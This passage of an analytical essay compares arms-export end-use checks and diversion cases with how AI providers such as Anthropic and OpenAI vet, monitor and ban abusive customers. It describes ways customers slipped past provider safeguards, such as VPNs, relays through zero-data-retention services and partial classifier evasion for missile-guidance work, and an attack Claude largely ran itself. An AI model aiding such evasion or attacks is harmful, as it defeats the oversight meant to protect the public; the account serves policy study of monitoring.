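The 226 checks closed in 2022 do not support even that limit, because they were not random and some took place before the goods had shipped, when there was nothing yet to divert. If only half had taken place after delivery, the limit would double to about 2.7%. It would double again if inspectors detected only half of the diversions among the goods they checked. The rule also applies only when no diversions are found. If the three unauthorised retransfers count as diversions, the limit for 226 random checks rises to about 3.4%.

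The 67 unfavourable cases are a bigger problem. Officials documented no diversion in them, but diversion may still have occurred. Even if all 159 favourable results were correct, between zero and 67 of the 226 deals (0–30%) could have involved a diversion. That range applies only to the deals that officials checked.

The favourable results are somewhat reassuring, though. Officials had picked deals that worried them and cleared about 70%. If their warning signs identify riskier deals, unchecked deals should do at least as well. But a favourable check covers the buyer on only one day, and the buyer may keep the weapons for decades.

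European inspections are too few to establish how often exported weapons are diverted. *Tackling (Arms)Diversion* (Camello, 2020) lists Germany's first seven inspections, from India in 2017 to Jordan in 2019, and reports that none found irregularities. Even if Germany had chosen those seven at random, the result would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 35%. Swiss inspectors had made 41 visits by then and found some breaches. Swiss officials gave examples of the penalties but did not name the countries.

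An exporter would need about 300 random inspections without a single diversion to show, with the same confidence, that the diversion rate was below 1%. At five or six visits a year, Switzerland would need more than half a century to complete them. An AI provider could draw a random sample much more easily because every request passes through its servers, but a reviewer would still have to recognise misuse in the text.

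### Overdue inventories in Ukraine

The 59% figure comes from *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), a report by the Defense Department's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, on sensitive weapons under enhanced monitoring. By 2 June 2023, Ukraine had received an estimated $1.699 billion worth of such items, and inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion worth.

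The department calls an item "delinquent" if nobody counts it within 90 days of its entry in the department's database, or within 365 days of its last inventory. A missile can therefore become delinquent while sitting in a locked storehouse. It can also remain delinquent after Ukrainian soldiers have fired it, if nobody has reported the firing to the Americans.

The share of overdue items, by number rather than value, fell from 87% in February 2023 to 60% in early June and 56% in mid-July. The inspector general credits better inventory procedures. Ukrainian soldiers had begun to scan barcodes and report the results themselves. The drop would be hard to explain if the figures measured missing weapons, because Ukraine would have had to recover a very large number of them in five months.

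It helps to look at who did the counting. The inspector general's staff drew a sample of 174 items that had entered the database between October 2022 and February 2023:

| Who counted the item | Share of sample |
|---|---:|
| US embassy team, in a neighbouring country before delivery | 27% |
| US embassy team, inside Ukraine | 9% |
| Ukrainian forces, inside Ukraine | 42% |
| Nobody | 22% |

More than half of the completed counts came from the Ukrainian army, which the Americans were supposed to be monitoring. The Ukrainians had ten barcode scanners and kept them at supply depots, not at the front. Weapons often moved to the front within days of arriving, and an embassy official said there was no safe way to count them there.

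Missing records can also make the figure look better than it should, because a weapon that is not in the database cannot be counted as overdue. In February 2023 the database lacked records of more than half of the gripstocks (the part a soldier holds to fire the missile) that Ukraine had received for its Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. Staff entered the missing gripstocks seven to 15 months after the transfer.

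Donations from other countries caused a similar problem. If an ally gave Ukraine American-made missiles, the database might still list them in the ally's stock. According to GAO, Defense Department officials have since acknowledged that their records of such transfers are inaccurate.

The inspector general's evaluation did not cover whether anyone had diverted these weapons. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements*, the inspector general warned that high rates of overdue inventories "may increase the risk of theft or diversion". If nobody counts a missile for a year, its theft may go unnoticed for that long.

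Defense Department officials have consistently said they have no sign of a serious diversion problem. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps ‘delinquent’ tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* quotes Colin Kahl, then a senior official, telling Congress in February 2023 that "we are not seeing any evidence of systemic diversion". Kahl also admitted that there would always be things officials didn't see, which was significant because 87% of the closely tracked items were overdue for a count at the time.

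The department's position had not changed by June 2026. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026) relays a statement from the US military's European Command that the department had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse. Ukraine had reported losing closely monitored weapons, all during combat. However, the department does not count weapons the enemy captures as illicit diversions.

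The statement deserves some weight because American criminal investigators look into allegations about aid to Ukraine, the inspector general has staff there, and Ukraine has a strong reason to keep scarce missiles for its own defence. Large-scale diversion would probably have left some trace after four years of war, but smaller thefts are much harder to rule out.

A later audit found worse record-keeping for US military aid to Israel. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) describes the inspector general's report, which covers aid after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In November 2024, the Defense Department had records for only 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war in Gaza.

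This figure is not directly comparable with the Ukrainian one, because recording an item is different from counting it on time. The causes were similar, though. Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel, and warned that hostile actors could obtain sensitive weapons technology. As in Ukraine, the percentage measures how well American officials kept track of the weapons, and it would have been the same whether or not the other 56% were in Israeli storehouses.

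### Weapons found in conflicts

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, documents weapons found in conflicts and traces them back towards the point where they left lawful possession. Tracers can use the marks on a weapon to identify its maker, then ask the maker who bought it.

The organisation had documented more than 11,093 cases of diversion in 23 countries in conflict since 2011, according to its August 2018 digest, cited by Camello. That averages about 1,600 cases a year.

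The State Department's finding of no diversions in 2022 does not conflict with this total. Blue Lantern covers commercial sales by American companies, while Conflict Armament Research may come across weapons from any exporter, including weapons sold many years earlier.

In one case, Bulgaria legally sold machine guns and rockets to Iraq between 2005 and 2011. Islamic State took most of them when it captured Mosul in June 2014, and some were later found in Kobane, a city the group was trying to conquer. An inspector who visited the Iraqi arsenals in 2013 could have accurately reported that every machine gun was in its proper place.

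Camello counts this as a proven case of diversion, although Islamic State seized the weapons in battle. US officials, by contrast, would not call the capture of a missile in Ukraine an illicit diversion. Two organisations could therefore agree on what happened to every weapon and still report different totals, because they define diversion differently.

Counting recovered weapons also creates a bias. A researcher who examines weapons held by armed groups will mostly find diverted ones, because such groups rarely have a lawful supplier. Weapons that stayed with their authorised owners never enter the sample, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often exported weapons are diverted.

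Blue Lantern checks start from licensed deals, so officials can calculate what share of the checked deals raised problems, but they may never hear about a weapon that turns up on a battlefield ten years later. Field researchers can find such a weapon, but they cannot tell how many others from the same shipment are where they should be.

The field total of 11,093 also undercounts diversions. Researchers can document a weapon only if they reach it, and can trace it only if its marks are readable and someone has kept the sales records. They are likely to miss ammunition that has already been fired and rifles that a corrupt officer has sold to criminals in a peaceful country. The total could also rise just because researchers visited more places, so it doesn't show that diversion is common among exported weapons.

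Field evidence can reveal diversions that the exporter's own checks missed. In 2011, Swiss journalists discovered that Libyan rebels were using ammunition that the Swiss company RUAG Ammotec had sold to Qatar in 2009. Qatar blamed an "error in military logistics", and Switzerland froze arms exports to the country for six months. Switzerland had not yet begun its inspections, but inspectors in Qatar would probably have learned little because the ammunition had already left the country.

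Investigators can occasionally reconstruct a whole sale and calculate what share was diverted. The German manufacturer Heckler & Koch went on trial over more than 9,000 G36 rifles sold to Mexico. Germany had banned deliveries to four Mexican states because of human rights concerns, but nearly half of the rifles were diverted there. However, this sale attracted attention because it had gone badly wrong. In 2011, the year the case came to light, a photograph showed police in Guerrero, one of the four states, firing G36 rifles at a student demonstration.

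## How do buyers get around certificates and inspections?

A buyer who plans to pass weapons on must satisfy the licensing official who reads the end-user certificate, and may have to satisfy an inspector after delivery. Exporters inspect so few deliveries that most buyers deal only with the official. People have got past both, often by simple methods.

### What belongs on a certificate

*End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010) compared guidelines from the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. All three required the names and addresses of the exporter and the end user, the country of final destination, a description of the goods with their quantity or value, and the intended use. A representative of the end user had to sign the document and, where appropriate,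 promise not to use the goods for anything else. A ban on re-export was optional in all three. Only the Wassenaar list included consent to an on-site inspection, also as an option.

An official has to authenticate a certificate and also verify its claims, for instance by finding out whether the army named on it ordered the rifles. Sweden made authentication easier by printing its own certificates on banknote paper and having the signed copy returned through its embassy in the buyer's country. These measures make forgery difficult, but a buyer can still make false statements on a genuine certificate.

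*Who's Buying?*, a 2008 Small Arms Survey chapter, describes a genuine certificate that a trafficker acquired from Rwanda's defence ministry in 2003. An authorised official had signed it on ministry letterhead but left out the date, the supplier and the description of the weapons. A trafficker could fill these in later and copy the form for reuse. According to one observer, the Rwandan certificate cost $200, and one from an official in Chad cost $2,000.

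At those prices, the official would not defend the certificate if an exporting country asked about it, so a call to the ministry would expose it. A few corrupt officials would assure any caller that the deal was legitimate, but this service was much rarer and cost far more, sometimes a percentage of the whole deal. Calling the ministry about one of these certificates would only make the exporter more confident in it.

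### Seventy-five documents behind diverted weapons

In 2019 Conflict Armament Research analysed 75 end-use documents that it had received from 15 countries while tracing diverted arms and ammunition. The documents were issued over a 20-year period.

Domit and colleagues report that only 35 of the documents clearly named an exporting company, and only 14 gave its full address and details. Another 17 partly identified the exporter, and 23 did not identify it at all. Nearly half of the certificates had no unique reference number. The same authority issued two documents five years apart with the same number. Domit and colleagues think poor record-keeping is a more likely explanation than fraud.

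Traffickers can exploit gaps like these. Bromley and Griffiths cite a 2005 certificate, allegedly from Equatorial Guinea, that did not identify the exporter. Several brokers could have used it to apply for licences in several countries. Without a reference number, officials in those countries would have struggled to notice that they were all looking at the same document.

The study shows that exporting countries accepted some very poor paperwork. It does not show that poor paperwork leads to diversion, because every document in the sample came from a transfer that went wrong. Testing that would require a comparison with certificates for weapons that stayed with their owners. If about 35 out of 75 such certificates also named the exporting company, a missing name would not help an official judge the risk of diversion, but if 70 did, it would be a useful warning.

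The sample, like the organisation's field total, covers only weapons that investigators could trace. Some may also have been stolen or captured years after delivery, which a better certificate would not have prevented.

Almost all of the 75 documents contained a promise not to re-export the weapons, in 19 wordings. Such a promise isn't enough by itself, but the sample doesn't show how many other buyers kept their weapons because they had signed one.

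### Forged papers

In July 2006, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained a certificate for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets, apparently from the government of Burkina Faso. Burkina Faso confirmed that it was false. The forger had modelled it on an authentic document with the same date and reference number. The broker named on it had close links to a Hungarian firm with no licence to broker arms and to a Seychelles company that had been off the register since 2005. Its stated director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer, apparently a victim of identity theft. The experts never learned who the real buyer was.

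In a cruder case, a Polish official approved a sale to the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen" two years after that country had ceased to exist, and the weapons went to Croatia.

Small Arms Survey's *Deadly Deception*, a companion chapter on diversion, describes a more damaging forgery. In 2000 Nicaragua relied on a false certificate from a broker when it authorised the sale of 3,000 assault rifles and 2.5 million rounds of ammunition to the Panamanian police. The ship *Otterloo* delivered the weapons to a Colombian paramilitary group instead. Investigators from the Organization of American States concluded that "one telephone call could have prevented the entire arms diversion". The Panamanian police apparently knew nothing about the order, so they would have had no reason to confirm it.

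A forger can also prepare different papers for different readers. In 2002 brokers moved 200 tons of old Yugoslav weapons and ammunition to Liberia in six flights. They gave the Yugoslav authorities forged Nigerian certificates, and gave the transport agent a second set of papers that listed the correct destination but described the cargo as mine drilling equipment. Either set might have looked plausible to an official who never saw the other.

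### Genuine papers from corrupt officials

Forgeries are fairly easy to expose if somebody checks them, so traffickers benefit from having an accomplice in the buyer's government. In 1992 Polish officials rejected blatantly fraudulent papers from the arms broker Monzer al-Kassar. According to UN investigators, al-Kassar and an associate then recruited the head of procurement for the Latvian armed forces, who signed documents naming Latvia's military as the end user. He did so in exchange for 300 rifles and 250,000 rounds of ammunition, which were unloaded when the ship reached Latvia. The rest of the weapons went on to Somalia.

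Peru is a harder case because the Jordanian government, which had agreed to sell it 50,000 surplus rifles, made some effort to check the deal. The certificates were authentic, the order was plausible for an army of 115,000, and Jordanian officials consulted a local US intelligence agent, who reportedly endorsed the sale. But high-ranking Peruvian officials, including the former intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos, were behind a scheme to divert the rifles. In 1999 a cargo plane parachuted 10,000 of them to the FARC, a Colombian rebel group.

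Small Arms Survey argues that Jordan could have prevented or at least delayed this by sending somebody with the shipment, for little more than the cost of a return flight. That is probably true of the parachutes, but Ukraine did send an escort when it sold five million rounds of ammunition to Côte d'Ivoire in 2000. The escort accompanied the cargo to Abidjan. Shortly after taking custody of it, the Ivorian military began loading it onto a plane for Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo. An escort can confirm delivery to the authorised buyer, but that doesn't help if the buyer is involved in the diversion.

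### Vague end users, brokers and transit countries

Some certificates are so vague that an official has little to verify. A few of the 75 documents identified the end user only as "government", without naming a ministry or agency. If the exporter calls to confirm the order, it may not know whom to ask. And if the weapons later turn up with a militia, each agency can say that the weapons belonged to another.

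A buyer can also leave the intermediary's name off the certificate. Conflict Armament Research found in 2016 that a European state had authorised an ammunition export based on a certificate with the broker's name blacked out. The ammunition later ended up with an armed group in South Kordofan, Sudan. The redaction should have been a warning, although guidelines differ on whether a certificate must name intermediaries.

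A broker may control weapons on their way from the seller to the buyer, much as an AI reseller stands between a provider and the people using its model. In 2000 the Ugandan army received Slovak sub-machine guns that did not meet its specifications, and asked its broker to send them back. The broker instead sold them to a company in Guinea, which had 1,000 flown to Liberia before the Ugandan government discovered the deal and impounded the other 1,250. A rule requiring the government to report retransfers would have achieved little, because it had believed the guns were going back to the manufacturer.

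Import documents from a respectable country can be especially useful to a broker. In 2005 somebody used a Swiss import certificate to get permission to export 30,000 assault rifles and many other arms from Bosnia, supposedly to Switzerland. Bromley and Griffiths report that only 4,272 of the rifles arrived there. Most of the weapons exported under the certificate went to Iraqi government forces. The documents belonged to a Swiss broker, who denied any part in the Iraqi shipments and said that someone else had used them. Bosnian officials may well have worried less about a sale to Switzerland than about one to a country at war.

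Exporters can sometimes avoid a re-export promise without deceiving anyone. Swiss law allowed companies to send a certain amount of weapons parts abroad for assembly without such a promise covering the finished product. Swissinfo's *Uncensored report on arms exports reveals shortcomings*, on a leaked report by Switzerland's federal auditors, cites tanks that reached Qatar through Canada and pistol parts that reached Saudi Arabia through the United States. These exports were legal, so they were not diversions, but the weapons still reached countries that had made no promise to Switzerland about them.

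### Retransfer by a legitimate recipient

In the most awkward cases, a real buyer receives the weapons as promised and then gives them away. On 12 December 2015 Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the United States, with a certificate naming the United States as the end user. On 18 February 2016 Conflict Armament Research documented the missile's launch tube in Ramadi, Iraq.

Between 2014 and 2017 the organisation found that several countries, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, had passed on imported weapons without the original exporter's permission, apparently to Syrian opposition forces. Islamic State then captured or otherwise obtained some of them. The United States almost certainly understood the purpose of the certificates, since it runs the largest end-use monitoring system described here.

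The Bulgarian missile took less than ten weeks to reach Ramadi. A yearly inspection would have come too late to prevent that, though it could have detected the loss.

Inspectors would have had a better chance of detecting the diversion of helicopters that the United Arab Emirates bought from Belarus and Czechia. Belarus delivered four in 2014, and observers saw one of them the next year at an airbase in eastern Libya. Belarus told UN experts that the Emirates had never asked permission to pass it on. Czechia supplied seven more in 2015 under a licence that prohibited retransfer. All seven serial numbers appeared in a Libyan armed group's procurement contract from early 2017. An inspector who asked to see those seven helicopters would soon have found that they were missing.

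### The Heckler & Koch rifles

The German rifles that reached forbidden parts of Mexico, described in the previous section, came with official declarations from the Mexican authorities. Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained how the scheme worked in its judgment, BGH (2021).

Heckler & Koch sold the weapons to a branch of Mexico's defence ministry, which resold them to the states for their police. End-use declarations usually name a country, but these named individual Mexican states to assure the German Foreign Office that the weapons would not reach states it objected to. Mexican officials left those states off the list at the prompting of people working for the company. In January 2007, a team leader at the company and its sales agent planned to tell the Mexicans which states to name. Between 2006 and 2009, weapons and accessories worth €3.73 million went to states that the declarations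 had deliberately omitted.

According to VICE's *Controversial Guilty Verdict for Weapons Trafficking to Mexico Upheld*, police used rifles from these deliveries in the 2014 disappearance of 43 students in Guerrero.

German prosecutors had a problem because the export licences did not repeat the list of states. The Economics Ministry's licences stated only that the weapons were to remain in Mexico, and those from the export control office listed various police units in Mexico as the end users. A regional court in Stuttgart concluded that the declarations were required to get the licences but were not part of their content. The Federal Court of Justice found no legal error in this, so a rifle that went to Guerrero had still gone where the licence allowed.

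The prosecutors also argued that a licence obtained by fraud should not count. Under German administrative law, such a licence is unlawful but remains in force until the authorities withdraw it. Germany's foreign trade law nevertheless treats an export under such a licence as an export without one. The War Weapons Control Act had no equivalent provision, and the court held that only the legislature could add it.

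The court could therefore uphold convictions only under the foreign trade law. Two employees received suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months. Neither was punished over an application to export 370 rifles. The export control office had approved it based on the ministry's licence, without needing a declaration, so nobody could show that the office had relied on the false statement.

*Mexiko-Verfahren* (Himmelheber, 2024) reports that in March 2024 the court confirmed that Heckler & Koch must give up its entire €3.7 million in revenue from the illegal deliveries.

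German officials may share some blame for the deception. A 2018 paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, repeats a documentary's claim that the Economics Ministry told Heckler & Koch it could expect approval if the declarations no longer listed the four problem states. But the courts found that officials believed the declarations were true when they granted the licences.

ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021) quotes Holger Rothbauer, a lawyer who helped to bring the original complaint, as saying after the judgment that end-use declarations were "not worth the paper they are printed on". That goes a little too far, since two people were convicted over the false declarations and they cost the company a good deal of money. But only the German side was penalized, and for deceiving German officials. The parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages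 (2019), had already pointed out that the exporter was not liable for where the weapons ended up.

### Refused, remote and partial inspections

An inspector can find things that a certificate doesn't show, but only if the host lets the inspector see the weapons. In February 2025, Jordan did not let Swiss inspectors examine certain weapons. There was "no trace" of some others, according to Swissinfo's account of the Swiss report on the visit.

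Refusing to show inspectors a weapon and being unable to produce it are different findings. An army might refuse because it no longer has the weapon, or because it doesn't want foreigners in a particular base. Being unable to produce the weapon is more worrying, although bad records could still be the cause. Either way, the inspectors left without knowing where the weapons were, and the refusal may have protected Jordan from a worse finding.

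India cooperated more, but in November 2023 Swiss inspectors could physically examine only a small proportion of the weapons they had come to see. The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* (2024) reports that Indian officials showed the inspectors other weapons by video call, and that one call failed because the internet connection was too weak. SECO called the result "unsatisfactory". It had no evidence that India had passed any weapons on, but could not rule this out for the weapons its inspectors had not seen.

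A video call can be quite good evidence that a particular rifle exists if the inspector can read the serial number and choose which rifle to see next. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the room, because the person holding the camera decides where to point it. The inspector also can't easily tell whether the rifle is in the right armoury.

US officials have relied on similar methods in Ukraine, for better reasons. According to GAO's *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024), the audit discussed earlier, Ukrainian officers report on sensitive weapons by video call, email and text message. The US government's own security rules were the main reason American staff could not visit most areas beyond Kyiv. The Defense Department also stopped requiring a yearly check of every serial number in hostile environments.

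Defense Department officials argue that self-reporting improved accountability, because the alternative was no information about weapons near the front. That is a fair defence, but self-reporting works best when the recipient has nothing to hide, and an exporter that knew this would have little need for inspections.

Even an in-person inspection may cover only some of the weapons. Domit and colleagues say Swiss inspectors try to check every item against the delivery list, but the leaked Swiss audit suggests they often fell well short. In 2014 they checked 11 of 26 armoured vehicles in Brazil and a quarter of the guns in Ukraine. In 2015 they checked 113 of 500 guns in Mexico. SECO dismissed the audit as "one-sided" and "arbitrary" and said it contained numerous errors. A partial count can also have an innocent explanation, since police officers carry their guns with them.

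A partial count can still be useful, depending on who chooses the weapons. If ten of the 500 guns in Mexico had been missing, and the inspectors had picked 113 serial numbers at random and asked to see those guns, they would have had about a 92% chance of picking at least one missing gun. But if their hosts had chosen which 113 guns to show them, the other 387 could all have been missing without the inspectors noticing.

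### The case for certificates

Bromley and Griffiths acknowledge that even a complete certificate can accompany an illegal transfer, but they believe higher standards would prevent many diversions. Defenders of certificates argue that they create a legal commitment, leave a trail for investigators and make lying riskier.

The legal commitment seems the weakest of these benefits. In the Mexican case it depended on a technical question about what the licence contained, and the courts punished only people within the exporter's own country. When the buyer is a foreign government, the exporter can cite the broken promise and refuse further sales, but governments are often reluctant to do that. Still, Switzerland's experience with its grenades shows that a clear promise is better than a vague one.

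The paper trail is more valuable because it helps investigators trace diverted weapons. Bulgarian officials could identify who had promised to keep the missile found in Ramadi, and the helicopters' serial numbers connected a Libyan contract to a Czech licence. Tracing can also prevent further harm. After the Colombian military seized some of the parachuted rifles and traced them to Jordan, the Jordanian government cancelled the sale, which kept another 40,000 rifles from leaving. Tracing doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty, but it does need records that identify the parties and the weapons, and many of the 75 documents lacked that information.

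How hard it is to use a false certificate depends on how carefully exporters check it. The Rwandan certificate cost $200 because its seller expected nobody to call the ministry. Al-Kassar needed an accomplice in the Latvian armed forces, whom he paid in rifles, only because Polish officials had rejected the first set of papers. The weapons still reached Somalia, so the careful check made the diversion more expensive but didn't prevent it. But a trafficker who needs a senior official's help has fewer people to buy from, and any of them might refuse or talk.

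## How do AI providers detect and cut off abusive customers?

An arms exporter's best chance to stop a bad sale comes before delivery, while an official can still check the certificate and refuse the licence. An AI provider never makes a final delivery, so besides checking customers when they sign up, it can examine each request they send and review old requests if something looks wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI do all of this to some extent, and they close accounts when they find serious abuse. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That number is hard to interpret because one customer can hold thousands of accounts and some of the bans were mistakes.

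### Sign-up and identity checks

A new customer must accept the provider's terms and be in a country the provider serves. The customer's internet address roughly shows their location, but a virtual private network (VPN) can make someone in Moscow appear to be in Madrid. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators of a propaganda campaign in Latin America used them through VPNs.

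Other sign-up details can look suspicious too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the accounts involved used disposable or randomly generated email addresses. Some used stolen or virtual payment cards, and one shared its internet connections with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

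Many honest people use a VPN or a virtual card, so none of these details proves much alone. They are more useful in combination, especially when hundreds of new accounts share them. Anthropic uses such metadata (information about an account and its traffic) to find resellers' accounts. Metadata should still be useful even when a customer has zero data retention.

Neither company checks every customer's identity. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic is introducing a check for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. Individuals must show an original passport, driving licence or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who represents an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents.

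Anthropic can also require this identity check when it sees signs of abuse, including unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, the company has not said what share of its users will face a check.

OpenAI ties verification more closely to particular products. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that the company was considering requiring organisations to pass a check before using some future models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes checks on businesses, individuals, or both. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official business or tax registers and screen it for risk. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to hold many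 verified accounts.

The two companies treat failed verification differently. OpenAI normally lets an organisation it turns down keep its existing access, but doesn't tell it why it was turned down. However, OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age to keep using its services at all, and may deactivate their accounts if they don't.

An identity check is like authenticating an end-user certificate. It can establish that a passport is real and belongs to the person holding it, but not what that person plans to do. The Latvian procurement chief who signed for Monzer al-Kassar's weapons could have passed one, because he was who he claimed to be. OpenAI may also ask a business about its activities or how it intends to use the models, which is closer to what an arms exporter asks, but the answer is only the customer's own statement.

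### Automated checks on requests

Once a customer starts using the model, classifiers examine the requests. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists other tools the company uses, including reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Staff may then review what these systems flag.

Some of Anthropic's classifiers target particular dangers. One blocks help with high-risk biological research, and the company recently added a set for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all requests from a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop missile guidance software. The group later test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

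A customer whose request is blocked normally loses only that answer, but repeated violations can have more serious consequences. For API customers, Anthropic bases warnings on thresholds for violations across the whole account, so one odd request from a company that sends millions presumably won't trigger a warning.

OpenAI also sets thresholds for suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a customer's traffic exceeds one, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models concerned. Here too, it can keep access open for the customer's other users only if the customer has supplied safety identifiers. This procedure applies to organisations without zero data retention.

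The rules for biology and chemistry are stricter. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated them, it blocks that user's identifier from all future requests to GPT-5, and it currently has no way to unblock one. A student wrongly blocked from a chemistry tutor would stay blocked under that identifier even if the tutoring company and OpenAI agreed that the block was a mistake.

Security specialists and some biologists with a good reason to ask dangerous-looking questions can apply to OpenAI for trusted access, which gives vetted customers capabilities withheld from the public. Approved organisations can't extend their cybersecurity access to customers or other outsiders, a rule similar to the ban on retransfer in arms sales.

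### Investigations and linked accounts

A blocked request can also lead to an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work might lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

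Anthropic's staff noticed that the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the research at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, Anthropic opened an investigation and found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform sent their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide what they wrote.

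Anthropic banned the accounts involved, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, but by starting from one blocked request, investigators had learned in fair detail who was using the service. US arms officials often had more evidence, such as the serial number of a missile in an adversary's hands, but made less use of it.

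Providers can also get leads from outside, and Anthropic says some of its own come from intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic discovered many of their accounts through press and other public reports, then found more by exchanging information privately with partners. American officials also learned from the news that some weapons had been misused.

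AI providers can search stored records of past use, while arms inspectors have no comparable record of how soldiers used their rifles. After several biology cases, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

Investigators then try to find the customer's other accounts. When Anthropic reports that it "disrupted" a weapons project, it means it banned every account it could link to the people involved. These can include accounts that look harmless on their own. A Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

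Identifying who is behind an account is harder than linking it to other accounts. One customer claimed to work for a US defence manufacturer while using Claude to draft a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic concluded that the customer was probably connected with a Chinese manufacturer but could not determine which one. It banned the account anyway for breaking its weapons and regional rules. To stop arms sales to a violator, a government would at least need to know which country or company the violator was.

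### Bans, appeals and shared findings

Anthropic's grounds for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy and creating an account from an unsupported location. It can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones. It may also suspend an account to protect the owner if someone appears to have hijacked it.

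Banned customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can appeal. Anthropic asks them to log in to the banned account and fill in a form, and its staff then review the case again. OpenAI accepts appeals through a link in its notification email or a separate form, and restores the account if the appeal succeeds. Each company decides appeals against its own bans. European Union law provides for out-of-court settlement of some content moderation disputes, so some European users may be able to take their case to an outside body.

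Appeals matter because automated systems can make mistakes on a large scale. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called rvarella asked about reports that a bug had closed accounts and that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts but did not give a number.

After a ban, the companies may warn others. In 2025 Anthropic banned a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a data theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The company began building a classifier for that type of attack and gave technical details to partners who might see the same person.

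Sharing information is especially useful when a customer uses several companies' models. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio used other companies' models to create pictures and suggest replies. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, told the other AI companies, and gave Apple and Google information about how the apps had passed their app store reviews.

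Google and Microsoft also publish their findings, which can help other companies recognise an attacker. In 2026 Google released a tracker on attempts to distil its models. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group using Claude had used the same method.

AI providers report child sexual abuse to an outside body more routinely than any other kind of abuse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that collects them. OpenAI sent 126,597, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

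### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed statistics on banned customers concern hacking. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic compared the users' actions with the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods.

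The most common use was preparing for an attack, such as by writing malware. Anthropic found this in 560 of the accounts (67.3%). Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to help with lateral movement, which means moving through a victim's network after getting into it.

Anthropic also gave the users risk scores. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Over the same period, users used Claude less for phishing, a common way of getting into a system, and more for finding valid accounts once inside. Anthropic concludes that attackers are using AI for later and more difficult stages of their work.

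This is plausible, but the way Anthropic chose the accounts allows another explanation. Of the accounts it banned for hacking during the year, it included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and was banned that afternoon would leave much less to assess than an attacker who worked for three weeks. If Anthropic got faster at catching the simple cases, fewer of them would have qualified, and the share of risky accounts in the study would have risen even if hackers had not changed.

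The change from 33% to 56% is a lot for improved detection to explain, and more capable models may well have contributed, but the study can't separate these causes. The 67.3% figure is a share of the bans that Anthropic could study, not of all hackers who use Claude. Conflict Armament Research's collection of 75 end-use documents had a similar limitation.

The results are more useful for deciding which warning signs to trust. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques is a poor way to find the experts. Risk scores also did not differ between users of the API, the chat website and Claude Code.

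Anthropic cites a state-sponsored espionage campaign that it stopped in November 2025. The attacker used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk users, but the campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. It was unusual because Claude carried out much of the attack by itself, with human input at only a few important moments.

### What do the ban totals measure?

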